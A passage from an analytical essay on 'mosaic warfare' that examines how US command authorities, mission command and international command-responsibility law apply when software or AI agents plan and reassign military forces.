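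Congress could not easily find out either. Representative Rob Wittman, a member of the House Armed Services Committee, says he is confident that there is a human in the loop during strikes, but the NOTUS article reporting this is headlined *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still setting out what lawmakers should ask defense officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

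The Pentagon could answer part of the question by publishing how many proposed targets human reviewers rejected and how long they took to decide. But a rejection rate close to zero could mean either that the software was excellent or that reviewers were approving whatever it showed them. Testers could distinguish the two by putting known errors into an exercise, such as a school labeled as a barracks, and counting how many the reviewers caught.

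## Who holds authority over forces that an algorithm assigns

When software proposes that three units work together, someone must have the authority to order each of them to do so. This question barely came up in Clark and colleagues' wargames, because each planning cell received its share of the force. Real American units have several superiors at once. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the armed services recruit, train and equip units, then provide them to combatant commands, which conduct operations. A combatant command is a headquarters with a broad, lasting mission and forces from several services. US Central Command, for example, runs operations in the Middle East.

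### Four kinds of authority

Congress defined the powers of combatant commanders in Title 10 of the U.S. Code. They may direct operations, joint training and logistics, organize and employ their forces, set the chain of command, and assign command functions to subordinate commanders. They may also suspend subordinates and convene courts-martial. The military calls these powers combatant command authority, or COCOM, though people also use "COCOM" for the headquarters.

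Joint doctrine defines the finer divisions of authority: operational control (OPCON), tactical control (TACON) and support. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Capstone Series* describes doctrine as official advice and places the commander's judgment above it. The Pentagon could therefore redefine OPCON to suit new software without asking Congress, but it could not change Title 10, which is federal law.

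| Authority | What the holder may do | What it leaves out | Who may hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCOM | Everything in the list above | Duties that stay with the services, such as recruiting | Only a combatant commander, who cannot delegate it |
| OPCON | Organize and employ forces, assign tasks, set objectives | Logistics, discipline, internal organization and unit training, unless the combatant commander adds them | Any commander at or below that level, who may delegate it |
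| TACON | Direct movements and maneuvers in detail for an assigned task | Reorganizing the unit, changing its commander's function, supplying it | Any commander at or below that level, who may delegate it |
| Support | Set the targets, timing and priority of another commander's help | Choosing the helper's forces, tactics and methods | A commander whom a superior of both names as the one to be helped |

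In OPCON and TACON, "control" means the right to give orders, as it does in NATO's 1988 definition. A staff officer can plan a drone's flights without having TACON of the drone. So giving machines control, as Clark and colleagues propose, does not by itself give them OPCON or TACON of anything.

NATO uses the same abbreviations for somewhat different powers. Its members keep full command of their own forces and lend the alliance narrower authority. NATO's OPCON is usually limited by function, time or place, and does not allow its holder to use parts of a unit separately. A broader NATO authority, operational command, includes the power to reassign forces. If an ally lent the port a unit of six drones under NATO OPCON, software that sent three to the channel and three to the quays for separate tasks could exceed the authority the ally had granted, and a program built around the American definitions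 might not detect this.

### One task, three services

Suppose the port commander leads a joint task force, a temporary force drawn from several services, under the combatant commander for the region. An enemy aircraft has been dropping mines at night, flying low behind a headland that blocks the missile battery's radar. The software proposes that an Air Force radar plane track the aircraft, a Navy drone identify it by camera, and the Army battery shoot it down.

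| Unit | What the port commander holds | Who keeps wider authority | What the port commander may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army battery | OPCON | The combatant commander | Where it goes, what it does and which units it works with |
| Navy drone | TACON | The Navy's regional commander, who has OPCON | Where it flies for this task |
| Air Force radar plane | The right to support | The regional air commander, who has OPCON | What to watch, when and with what priority |

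All three arrangements depend on earlier decisions by the combatant commander, and those depend on the defense secretary having given that commander the units. By clicking "accept", the port commander would give the battery an order, direct the drone's flight, and call on the air commander for help. The air commander would have to provide that help as far as existing capabilities and other tasks allowed. If the air commander could not spare a plane, the software's plan would have to wait until the combatant commander settled the matter.

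Under these arrangements, whether the battery may fire still depends on the rules of engagement and on who has authority to approve an attack on an aircraft.

Splitting a unit is harder still. The software might calculate that one of the battery's launchers would be more useful under a ship's captain down the coast. *Understanding OPCON*, a U.S. Army article, argues that OPCON does not allow this because it does not cover a unit's internal organization. The article also criticizes joint doctrine for being unclear about which authority does allow a commander to break up an attached unit. The best reading, it suggests, is that the combatant commander has to delegate that power specifically. This is awkward for mosaic warfare, whose main attraction is that a commander can take forces apart and recombine them.

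In Clark and colleagues' process, the commander first releases units to the software, but can release only as much authority over them as he or she has. For each available unit, the software would therefore need a record of who holds which authority, for what task, until when and with what exceptions. A database could easily store these records, but somebody would have to keep them current during a battle.

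### Moving the drone in mid-operation

When software identifies a better use for a drone during an operation, who must approve the change depends on where the drone would be sent.

The port commander may be able to use a drone borrowed from the Navy for another task, such as following a minelaying boat, without a new transfer of authority. Tactical control (TACON) covers movements for the task that the drone's parent command assigned. If the Navy lent the drone to protect the port, the commander could send it after the boat, but if the Navy lent it only to identify aircraft, the commander would need the Navy's agreement.

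The port commander could also pass TACON down to the captain of a patrol ship in the same task force, but not to a task force defending another port. The combatant commander, who has authority over both task forces, would have to do that. Under the U.S. Code, assigned forces such as the drone's unit may move to a different combatant command only by authority of the defense secretary, under procedures that the president has approved. The secretary can also leave a unit where it is and tell one combatant commander to support another.

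The four moves could look almost the same on a map, and an algorithm that compared only distance, speed and chances of success would treat them alike.

The timing of the transfer also matters, because the battery is relying on the drone. An order transferring a unit normally specifies when the new commander takes over. Joint doctrine does not allow two commanders to exercise the same authority over the same force at once. If the software redirected the drone before the specified time, its operators would have instructions from two sources, and the battery might be about to fire at an aircraft that nobody could identify any longer.

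Two programs could easily produce that result. Small Wars Journal reports that the Pentagon made Maven the backbone of its joint command network in March 2026, but that every service is still building its own software to coordinate its forces. A Navy program might recall the drone while the task force's program still included it in its plans.

A safe procedure would leave the drone with the port commander until the new commander had accepted it and the battery had confirmed it could manage without the drone. But both steps take time, and saving time was one of the main reasons for using the software.

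The Joint Staff advises American headquarters to change command and control only when they have to, and as little as they can. It also advises them to think through the arrangements early, because later changes can disrupt a force. Software could remove much of the paperwork that helps explain this advice, but it could do less about the time a crew needs to learn what a new commander wants.

### When the network and the chain of command disagree

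Under context-centric C3, commanders direct whichever forces they can communicate with, but under American law and doctrine, authority does not depend on communication. If jamming cuts the port commander off from a patrol ship, the commander still has authority over it, just as the Joint Chiefs still had authority over the *Liberty* in 1967. Nor does the ship's captain gain the right to direct a passing Air Force drone because the ship's radio can reach it.

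Clark and colleagues rightly have the software leave out units that a commander cannot reach, since a plan that depends on them would fail. The software creates a problem when it assigns those units to another commander. A working link lets the new commander give them orders, but the right to do so has to come from a superior.

One of their other proposals would reduce the problem. They would replace component commanders, who each direct air, land or sea forces, with interdependent commanders of joint task forces. If one officer had OPCON of the battery, the drone and the radar plane, most of the software's changes would stay inside one command. Moves between task forces would still need a higher commander's approval.

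Neighboring commanders can also agree to help each other without a transfer of authority or an order from above. Officers jokingly call this HANDCON, or control by handshake. The bids in the mosaic process could work this way if each unit's own commander approved them. The Navy could then agree to send the drone to the port, but it could also freely recall it, even when the aircraft was already in sight.

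Congress treats who holds high command as a matter of formal record. Under a December 2025 amendment to the U.S. Code, a president who removes a combatant commander early must notify Congress within five days and give the reason. Authority over a drone is a far smaller matter, but an investigator might still need to know who held it at a given time. If command followed the network, the software's log might be the only record of that.

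### Granting authority in advance

A superior could solve much of this by deciding beforehand who takes over if communications fail. American forces already have several arrangements like this.

The most automatic transfer of authority is for exercises. When forces from elsewhere enter most regions for an exercise, the regional combatant commander gains tactical control (TACON) of them on arrival, without anyone making a new decision. This authority covers only the exercise and the forces' protection, so the commander may not use it to send them into an operation.

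In a major emergency, a regional combatant commander may usually take OPCON of nearly all the forces in the region, including those of other commands. The commander decides whether the emergency is serious enough, may not delegate that decision, and must report it immediately. The commander may not take forces already committed to missions that the defense secretary approved if doing so would interfere with those missions.

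The US Navy's *command by negation* gives subordinates more freedom. In a carrier group, the senior officer puts subordinate commanders in charge of defense against aircraft, submarines and other threats. They report what they intend to do and then do it, unless the senior officer says no. The Navy developed this approach during the Cold War, when a missile might arrive before anyone could ask for permission.

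Software could follow the same model, announcing that it was moving a drone and then moving it unless somebody objected, but the senior officer would have to be able to keep up. If software managed 30 units and reassigned each of them every 15 minutes on average, it would announce 120 changes an hour, or one every 30 seconds, which is too many for a commander to think seriously about each one. Silence is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the commander agreed, was busy with the previous change or never received the message. The Navy can accept this ambiguity partly because the person acting on the silence is an experienced officer who would have to defend the decision afterward.

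The US Air Force comes closest to the wording of the mosaic proposal. In 2021 it replaced its old formula, "centralized control and decentralized execution", with "centralized command, distributed control, and decentralized execution". An air commander keeps overall authority but can pass planning and coordination to other headquarters, which can carry on if the main operations center loses contact. The Air Force has also used the term "conditions-based authorities" for powers that subordinates may use once certain conditions are met. Like the mosaic proposal, its doctrine separates command from control, but it gives control to a subordinate commander with a staff rather than to a machine.

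For the port, the combatant commander could issue a standing order for lost contact. If headquarters has no contact with the eastern patrol ship for ten minutes, the ship's captain would take TACON of every drone east of the breakwater. The captain could use them only to protect shipping and would give them back when contact returned. Nothing in Title 10 seems to prohibit this, since a combatant commander may set the chain of command. The law is less clear on transfers between combatant commands. It requires the secretary's authority and an approved procedure, but it does not plainly require a separate decision for every transfer. A secretary could argue that a standing procedure is enough.

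### Proposals or standing permissions

On one view, the software has no authority over the forces. It works out which transfers would help, and people with the right to approve those transfers do so, just as they already approve orders drafted by their staff.

On the other view, standing permissions gradually move the real decisions into the program. Each permission may be reasonable and signed by an officer, but together they could mean that no person decided a particular captain should have the drones on a given night.

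Which view is right depends on how the permissions are written. Under the order about the eastern patrol ship, the combatant commander chose the captain, the drones and the purpose, and the software only measures how long the link has been down. Suppose the order instead gave the drones to whichever commander the software rated most able to use them. The captain who received them would still have TACON, since Title 10 provides for assigning command functions to subordinate commanders but makes no provision for software. But the program would have picked the captain, by weighing one officer's needs against another's. Congress gave the combatant commander the power to set the chain of command, and the program would be using much of that power.

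Clark and colleagues' process involves both measurement and judgment. Their software is mostly measuring when it divides a force according to which units can still communicate. But it also determines which tasks are so closely connected that they should have the same commander, a judgment that a senior officer used to make. It is reasonable to call the software an adviser when it divides the force, but the case is weak when it groups tasks, unless a person approves the result.

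### The Pentagon's new autonomy command

The Pentagon is creating a command for autonomous forces, but the command does not yet have authority over any units. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026. It is to be the 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), led by a four-star officer (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). It should start work late in 2027 (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*), but that date is uncertain because the command's start-up money depends on a budget bill that Congress may not pass (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*).

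The Autonomous Warfare Command's rank affects how much authority its commander has. In April, Hegseth had told lawmakers to expect a sub-unified command, which a combatant commander sets up with the secretary's approval (DefenseScoop, 2026). The head of such a command would have had OPCON at most, whereas a combatant commander has COCOM over whatever forces the secretary assigns. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also create a component command for the new organization, so it may well receive units of its own.

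The new command may, however, supply autonomous systems rather than direct them in battle. A Reuters report, reposted in Slashdot's *Pentagon Creates 'Autowarcom' to Expand AI and Drone Capabilities* (2026), describes the command's job as building and providing autonomous and robotic capabilities for the whole military.

Two existing bodies are easy to confuse with it. US Southern Command, which covers most of Latin America, set up its own Autonomous Warfare Command in April (SOUTHCOM, 2026). That command will deploy drones itself, with varying levels of autonomy, under the authority of Southern Command's commander. The other body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, is a Pentagon office. In July, the memo *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* gave a new manager oversight of the group's missions and funding, which does not include the right to order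 a drone into battle.

If the new command becomes a supplier, reassignment by software could become harder. Suppose the command lent the port a dozen drones and then wanted six of them for another region. If the secretary had transferred the drones to the port's combatant command, that commander could not send them to the other region, and the new command could not take them back. The secretary would have to approve the move, or have approved a procedure for such moves before the software proposed this one.

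## Mission command when software assigns the forces

Once it is settled who has authority over a drone, someone still has to decide how to use it. Under mission command, superiors leave that decision to subordinates, because people close to events often know things that headquarters doesn't. In the mosaic proposal, software would do much of the deciding.

### Seven principles

The U.S. Army lists seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Most of them prepare people for situations in which an order no longer makes sense.

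A mission order states the result the superior wants and leaves the method to the subordinate. The Army's 1905 field regulations said that an order "should not trespass on the province of the subordinate". The commander's intent adds the purpose, so that the subordinate can judge whether the stated result still serves it. Shared understanding means that both see the problem the same way, though they may reach different solutions.

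Disciplined initiative means following an order until it no longer fits the situation, then acting to achieve the commander's intent. The Army treats this as a duty. Subordinates who have time should first report the change and recommend a response, because the commander may be able to help. Those without time or contact must judge whether acting would further the commander's intent, and whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting the wider operation. If they are unsure whether to ask or act, the Army tells them to act, provided they stay within the intent.

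Competence and trust make this freedom tolerable. Commanders delegate more to people whose good judgment they have seen, and subordinates take initiative more readily when they expect support after an honest mistake. Risk acceptance means acting even though some decisions will turn out badly. The Army distinguishes it from gambling, which is risking the force without reasonable information about the outcome.

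Mission command requires people who can understand an order's purpose and sometimes depart from its wording. On the night of July 9–10, 1943, high winds scattered 3,400 American paratroopers over Sicily, far from their planned landing sites. Small groups attacked whatever enemy positions they found, cut communications lines and set up roadblocks. In the Army's account, the most exaggerated enemy reports put their number at ten times the true figure. The Army took the story from a popular military website, so the tenfold figure should be treated with some caution.

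### The mosaic case against mission command

Clark and colleagues envision very junior officers leading some of the cells that jamming cuts off. With little or no planning staff, these officers could compare only a few of the many ways to combine mosaic units.

Without a staff, the officer might choose badly or fall back on habit and doctrine. Relying on doctrine is a particular problem for mosaic warfare, which aims to confuse the enemy, because an enemy who has studied American doctrine can prepare for it. Software would do the work of the staff and could suggest plans that a staff would not normally consider. Some of these might look less likely to succeed than standard tactics but work better because the enemy would not expect them.

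Clark and colleagues want to keep mission command but object to it "as currently practiced." Their diagram of the process includes mission command among its principles, with lower-level units acting on their own under broad task orders. They also suggest that commanders' training should put more emphasis on creativity in writing those orders.

The missing staff is a serious problem, since no lieutenant could work out fuel, radio frequencies and flight paths for thirty drones in ten minutes. The argument about predictability is weaker, and it is presented only as a possibility. The paratroopers in Sicily had no staff with them and confused the enemy because they were not following a plan. But the paratroopers had a simpler job than combining ships, aircraft and drones.

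### Who decides how

The main objection is that the software would take over the work that mission command reserves for subordinates. A superior who issued one of the software's courses of action as an order would be giving the detailed instructions that a mission order leaves out.

How much this matters depends on an officer's place in the process. A lieutenant in charge of a cell would write the task orders, decide which units to release and choose among the plans, and so keep some say over the method. A boat captain in the same cell would receive a plan in which the software had already picked the route and tactics. Clark and colleagues mention a design that would leave more to the captain, in which small units could have their own decision aids and need only simple directions, much as a ride-share driver uses local knowledge to avoid traffic.

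Some of the loss of subordinates' discretion would be harmless. The Army wants tight control of actions that need exact timing, such as the landing phase of a helicopter assault, and few captains would mind if software chose their radio frequencies.

Planning also teaches the people who do it. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) argues that slow human habits, such as repetition, group discussion and restating ideas, give officers the understanding and trust they need to keep working toward the same end. It warns that new technology often replaces these habits. A captain who receives a finished plan, rather than helping to make it, may not know which parts were essential and which were guesses, or what to save when the plan fails.

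### A lieutenant out of contact

Suppose a lieutenant at the port has three armed boats and four drones on the eastern channel, with authority to direct them if contact fails. The task order is to keep the channel free of mines until dawn, with high priority and moderate risk. The lieutenant also knows the port commander's intent, which is that supply ships can enter, unload and leave, and that the cranes survive.

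At 3 a.m., with the radios jammed, a lookout sees two fast boats run through the channel without laying mines and turn toward the quays. The software recommends keeping every unit on mine patrol, because chasing the boats would make it easier for a minelayer to get through. This recommendation fits the task order well, but a clear channel will be of little use if the boats are carrying explosives to destroy the cranes.

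By the Army's tests, the lieutenant should act, because there is no way to ask and little time. Leaving the channel thinly guarded might let in a minelayer, and other cells are relying on the patrol, but losing the cranes would defeat the purpose of the operation. A reasonable choice is to send two boats after the raiders, leave the third boat and the drones in the channel, and report when the link returns.

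Clark and colleagues' process allows the lieutenant some initiative. The lieutenant can write a new task to stop the boats before they reach the quays, rank it first and run the software again.

The first difficulty is time. At 24 knots, raiders four nautical miles from the quays arrive in ten minutes. If the lieutenant's boats need six minutes to get into position, four minutes remain to decide. If typing the order, running the software and reading the result takes three minutes, the lieutenant has time for only one attempt. If that plan is poor, the lieutenant needs to overrule it, which the rules of the CSBA wargames did not allow. A real officer could call the boats by voice if any radio still worked, but the drones might continue with the old plan, and the software in other cells would predict the lieutenant's movements wrongly.

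The software may also lack the information needed to detect the problem. Task orders in the wargames had no separate entry for a task's purpose. A commander could write it under "context", but Clark and colleagues do not describe software that would interpret it. A system built on a modern language model might read the port commander's intent and warn that the cranes were in danger. It would be judging when an order no longer fits the situation, which is the core of disciplined initiative.

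McDowell and colleagues imagine software that would suit the lieutenant better. In one story, jamming cuts off a Major Mahomes, who compares the software's plans. The software predicts which plan other units will probably choose, and warns that a distant battalion is unlikely to pick the more ambitious one. The major refines the more ambitious plan for the unit and orders it to begin. In another story, a sergeant changes plans by sketching on a board or marking a part as bad. Both stories only illustrate a system the researchers hope for. Even in the major's story, the plan becomes workable because a captain in another company has already sent word to the battalion without waiting to be asked.

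### Rating machines against the principles

Hepworth and colleagues ask whether a machine could serve as the subordinate. They start from ratings that Robert Bunker published in 2020 through the Association of the United States Army, and change all four of his "yes and no" ratings to "yes", two of them with qualifications.

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | Not rated again |
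| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within set bounds |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Mutual trust | No | No |

They support the new ratings with an invented case in which a crewless vehicle carries a wounded soldier to surgery. The commander picks a partly covered route and tells the vehicle to prioritize concealment over speed. If a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. It slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 percent. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle sends a report, detects that it did not get through, and takes the detour. The commander approves it afterward.

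The story illustrates how a machine could follow an intent, but it doesn't show that any real vehicle can. The vehicle also departs only mildly from its orders. The commander had asked to hear about longer detours but had not forbidden them, and the vehicle never had to question its task. The lieutenant at the port, by contrast, had to decide that something outside the task order had become more urgent than the task.

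Some of the ratings look generous. Hepworth and colleagues write that nobody has measured or even defined a machine's understanding, so their "yes" for shared understanding can mean little more than the commander's confidence in how the machine behaves. Their "yes" for risk acceptance relies on a machine's ability to calculate risks. But in the story the commander chose how much danger the soldier should face, and would have had to answer for the soldier's death.

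They rate mutual trust "no" because the machine cannot trust people back, and suggest that one-way confidence may be enough. That is plausible for the vehicle, but a lieutenant needs to believe that the commander will forgive a mistake. If the lieutenant overrules the software and loses a boat, the log will contain the rejected plan's better predicted odds. An officer who expects the inquiry to begin with those odds has a strong reason to accept the software's plan. Software could therefore weaken trust between lieutenants and their commanders. The table misses this danger because it rates machines only as subordinates.

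### AI agents as subordinates

In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) argues that armed forces should treat AI agents as subordinates under a human commander. Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, runs dozens of agents on home computers. Their mission is to buy underpriced AI hardware before resellers do, and they keep working when he can't be reached.

Nichols argues that agents can work toward a purpose for long periods and delegate tasks to other agents, so no person writes every instruction. Military commanders are used to this. They test subordinates, give them intent and limits, set the conditions for calling off a mission, and learn how far to trust them by seeing how they perform when out of contact. The tests have to cover each kind of mission because agents' abilities are uneven. He notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in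 all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task.

Under Nichols's scheme, the commander owns every authority and every risk. A superior can retrain, relieve or punish a person who fails, but an agent has no career to lose and, in law, no guilty mind. The commander therefore remains answerable for tasks delegated to agents, and Nichols wants the rules to say so explicitly so that nobody can use an agent's actions as an excuse. He proposes year-long trials in units of ten people, including a lawyer and an officer who certifies the technology. The trials would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and exclude physical force. Each unit would record its models, its orders, the tasks it gave agents and any human interventions.

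One strong reply starts from Nichols's concession that a ship's captain who receives authority also answers for its use, but an agent cannot. The word "subordinate" therefore only partly fits an agent. The commander's ownership of every risk could also become a formality. If agents create more agents and give them tasks that no human wrote, the commander answers for decisions that he or she had no chance to consider. This is what Pigeau and McCann call ineffectual command, in which a commander has high responsibility but too little authority. Firm limits and small units reduce the problem, so Nichols's trials are easier to defend than his general rule.

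The word could also mislead people who work with agents. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that follows the platoon sergeant everywhere because of a quirk in its programming, and soldiers who mistake this for loyalty. Soldiers might just as easily mistake an agent's fluent reply for an understanding of the commander's intent. Nichols's best proposals, the tests and the records, would be equally useful if the Army called the agent a tool. He admits that his own experience is weak evidence for his other proposals, since a failure in his basement costs him only money.

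### More delegation or more central direction

Some writers expect AI to help armies delegate. *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, an Army War College article, links better data management to decentralized decisions. It also says that mission command depends on highly proficient units and on decision-makers at every level who share an ethos and ways of fighting. *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) calls officer education the most important change that AI agents will require, ahead of computing power and cybersecurity.

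Theo Lipsky, a US Army captain who teaches at West Point, makes the best case for the opposite forecast in the Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy's Complaint*. He argues that if every headquarters consults the same model, the army has centralized its judgment in that model, even if no general gives an order. The army then loses what its doctrine calls "subordinate ingenuity".

Suppose an enemy tries the same trick on ten cells, and each has a 10 percent chance of falling for it. If the ten officers judge independently, the chance that all are fooled is one in ten billion. If all ten follow one model that responds the same way in every cell, the chance is 10 percent. The average number of cells fooled is one in both cases, but only the shared model carries a serious risk of losing all ten at once. Real officers share training and doctrine, so their risk falls somewhere between the two. Nichols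 also recognizes that agents built on the same model can fail together, but points out that finding one flaw lets engineers correct every copy.

Lipsky also claims that AI handles new problems poorly, but this claim has become less convincing as models have improved. His argument about centralization doesn't depend on it, since even an excellent model may give every lieutenant much the same advice.

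Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, share his worry about reliance on common models. They add that officers develop intuition through practice, and that automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, gradually erodes it. A fictional scenario in Military Strategy Magazine shows an extreme case of the pressure to defer, in which an officer suspects a trap while an AI that has been right all week counts down sixty seconds for a decision. Clark and colleagues hope that a good record will make commanders more willing to accept the software's plans, but it would also make a rare bad plan harder to refuse.

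Nichols thinks the outcome depends partly on where the model runs. A unit that relies on a company's distant servers loses its planning model when the enemy jams the link, which is just when junior officers in mosaic warfare are supposed to plan for themselves. He wants units to control models that run on their own equipment. But an enemy could capture that equipment and learn the tactics built into the model, which would bring back the predictability that Clark and colleagues hoped to avoid. Nichols would therefore send forward only models whose loss the force could accept.

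Lacey (2026) makes a more extreme forecast in *Humanity's Last Order*, an essay for Small Wars Journal. Neither generals nor lieutenants would decide much once fighting began, because a side that slowed its AI to let people intervene would lose at once. Commander's intent would be decisive, but machines would interpret it. This may apply to some contests between automated forces, but not to the lieutenant, who had several minutes to decide.

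Berntsen, Hürlimann and Kern (2026), in *Emerging Disruptive Technologies And Mission Command Principles*, scored US doctrines, technologies and operations from 1989 to 1993 as −1, 0 or +1. They treated technology as able to both help and hinder mission command, and read the Army's 1993 operations manual as a correction in favor of mission command. The scores depend on their judgment, but their reading suggests that an army can respond to the effects of its equipment by changing its doctrine.

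Both forecasts could come true, because decisions can move forward to smaller units even as fewer people shape them. This is more likely if every cell uses the same software and can only accept its plans or ask for others, and less likely if officers can edit plans and have learned to make their own. Hepworth and colleagues cite a study in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where people directed machines than in teams where machines directed people, so the next generation of officers may want the freedom to edit and make plans.

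Lipsky would have officers learn to plan without AI first and requalify regularly throughout their careers. He would also give them faulty models in exercises, as George Marshall gave students bad maps at the Infantry School between the world wars, and grade them on whether they noticed. The exercises should include sound plans that serve the wrong purpose, because an officer can check a bad map against the ground but can recognize the lieutenant's problem only by knowing what the port commander wanted.

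## Whether machine control amounts to command

Whether a captain is still in command when software has chosen the ship's route, partners and tactics depends on what "command" means. If command is a kind of work, the software in the mosaic proposal would do some of it. No machine can hold command as a legal position, although a human commander can lose so much control that holding it means little. Clark and colleagues draw the line according to who sets the tasks, and the AI agents of 2026 come close to that line.

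### Sorting the steps by function

Pigeau and McCann's table separates creating or changing a structure or process, which is commanding, from running one that already exists, which is controlling. Because they limit command to people by definition, the table can test software only if one sets that limit aside and looks at the acts alone. The steps that Clark and colleagues describe then fall out like this:

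| Step | Who does it | Kind of act | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the approach and write task orders | Commander | Commanding | Sets the conditions for starting and stopping |
| List the units within reach | Software | Controlling | Applies a fixed rule |
| Release units to the software | Commander | Commanding | Decides what the software may use |
| Collect bids from the units | Software | Controlling | Follows an established procedure |
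| Form a new force package | Software | Commanding | Creates a structure |
| Devise new tactics | Software | Commanding | Creates a process |
| Predict whether a plan will work | Software | Controlling | Runs an existing model |
| Choose a plan | Commander | Commanding | Starts the action |
| Send out the orders | Staff, later software | Controlling | Relays a decision unchanged |
| Report events the commander listed | Units | Controlling | Monitors a plan in progress |
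| Regroup units after a surprise | Software | Commanding | Changes a structure because the situation demands it |

Three of the software's steps are acts of command, and Clark and colleagues value these steps most because they want force packages and tactics that a human staff would not normally consider. The more original the software's plans are, the harder it is to call its work control.

Sending out orders counts as control if the sender doesn't change them, even though it looks like the clearest case of command. By this test, letting the software issue orders, which Clark and colleagues expect at a later stage, would matter less than letting it devise the plan.

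Pigeau and McCann count creating a new plan as command, whatever method produced it. A staff officer who creates one is therefore commanding, even when following the Army's planning procedure. By the same test, an auction's output is not all control just because programmers established its procedure. The case for calling the output control is stronger when a program only picks from a short list of standard packages.

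In 2002 they wrote that plans do not change by themselves and that algorithms do not set their own starting conditions. In the mosaic process, the commander would still set the starting conditions by supplying the tasks, the estimate of the enemy and the units. But the plan could change by itself, because the software could regroup the force in the middle of an operation.

Performing some acts of command does not make the software a commander. Annett and Giordano (2025) similarly argue in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* that a system can perform particular functions autonomously without being autonomous as a whole. People do not command all the time either. Pigeau and McCann note that people can choose to work as extensions of a control system, and that this is often efficient. A port commander who approves every plan unread comes close to doing this. Choosing a plan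 is commanding only if the commander might have chosen differently, so the quick acceptance of plans in the CSBA wargames is a little worrying.

### The line between narrow and general AI

Clark and colleagues call their software narrow AI because it would support one function, predicting how operations will turn out within the limits of the commander's task orders. By their definition, it would become general AI if it also chose the tasks, wrote the task orders and approved the plan.

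This is an unusual use of the term. Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, uses the more common meaning, a system that performs every cognitive task at least as well as people do. Clark and colleagues' example concerns the jobs a system has, regardless of its ability. A crude script could do all three jobs with hardly any intelligence by repeating last night's tasks whenever contact failed and approving whichever plan scored highest. A highly capable model would still count as narrow as long as people kept those jobs.

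In ability, the agents of 2026 are already close to the line between control and command, or over it. *Agentic Warfare*, by Scale AI, a company that sells such systems to the military, defines agents as goal-driven systems that use memory and tools to act with some autonomy, guided by human intent and oversight. An agent with a goal can work out which tasks serve that goal. Nichols's agents, described earlier, also hand tasks to one another, so they write task orders of a kind. Approving a plan is technically the easiest of the three jobs, since a program with permission to send an order can send it.

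Military agents therefore remain under human command mostly because of a rule about who gives approval. There is also reason to doubt how well they would choose. The Air Force's published tests have measured how software responds to a given problem, and they provide little evidence about whether it could decide what a campaign should try to achieve.

Lacey still calls today's systems narrow, but he reports that adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, to the Maven targeting system made targeting ten times faster. Claude was not designed for one function and can also write software or summarize a treaty, so "narrow" increasingly describes the job people give a model rather than the model itself.

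It is also unclear at what level a person must choose the tasks. Suppose the port commander tells an agent to keep the channel free of mines. The agent decides to search the eastern half first, keep two boats in reserve and follow any vessel that stops. It then writes the orders and approves the plan. Clark and colleagues could reply that the agent is still exercising control, not command, because the commander set the main task. But if working toward a superior's goal ruled out command, only heads of state would command. The port commander also received a mission from a general, and still counts as commanding.

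The line Clark and colleagues draw between human command and machine control would be clearer if they named the level at which it falls. Their process suggests the lowest cell with a human leader, but an agent could still make a great many decisions below that level.

### Who is a commander in law

International criminal courts sometimes have to decide who was in command. Under the doctrine of superior responsibility, superiors can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Armies and militias do not always keep clear records of appointments, so judges have had to look at who held power in practice.

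The leading case concerns Čelebići, a prison camp in Bosnia where guards killed and tortured detainees in 1992. Zdravko Mucić, whom the trial judges had found to be the camp's de facto commander, argued on appeal that authority without a formal appointment should count only if it equaled formal authority. The ICTY (2001), the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, disagreed and held that a superior, appointed or not, must have *effective control*, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. Judges may presume that an appointed commander has this ability unless evidence shows otherwise.

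The appeal judges also wrote that "command" normally means the powers of a military superior, while "control" is wider and can include the powers of civilian leaders. NATO's 1988 definitions, by contrast, make control narrower than command.

Giving advice or even orders does not always amount to effective control. The judges in the Čelebići appeal held that substantial influence over the perpetrators is not enough. *Effective control v. substantial influence*, a page in the case-law database of the IRMCT, the successor to the tribunal that heard the appeal, records this holding. The Case Matrix Network, a legal research service, quotes the judgment on Dario Kordić, a Bosnian Croat politician. Kordić had tremendous influence and at times issued orders to troops, but the judges found that he was neither their commander nor their superior, because he could not prevent or punish their crimes.

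Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, covers military commanders and also anyone "effectively acting as a military commander", even without an appointment. Such a person is liable for crimes by forces under his or her effective control if the crimes resulted from a failure to control the forces properly, and the person knew or should have known about the crimes but did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent, stop or report them. Civilian superiors, who might include a contractor's manager, are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded clear information about them. The United States has not joined the court, but the ICTY treated effective control as part of customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

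### Why software cannot be that commander

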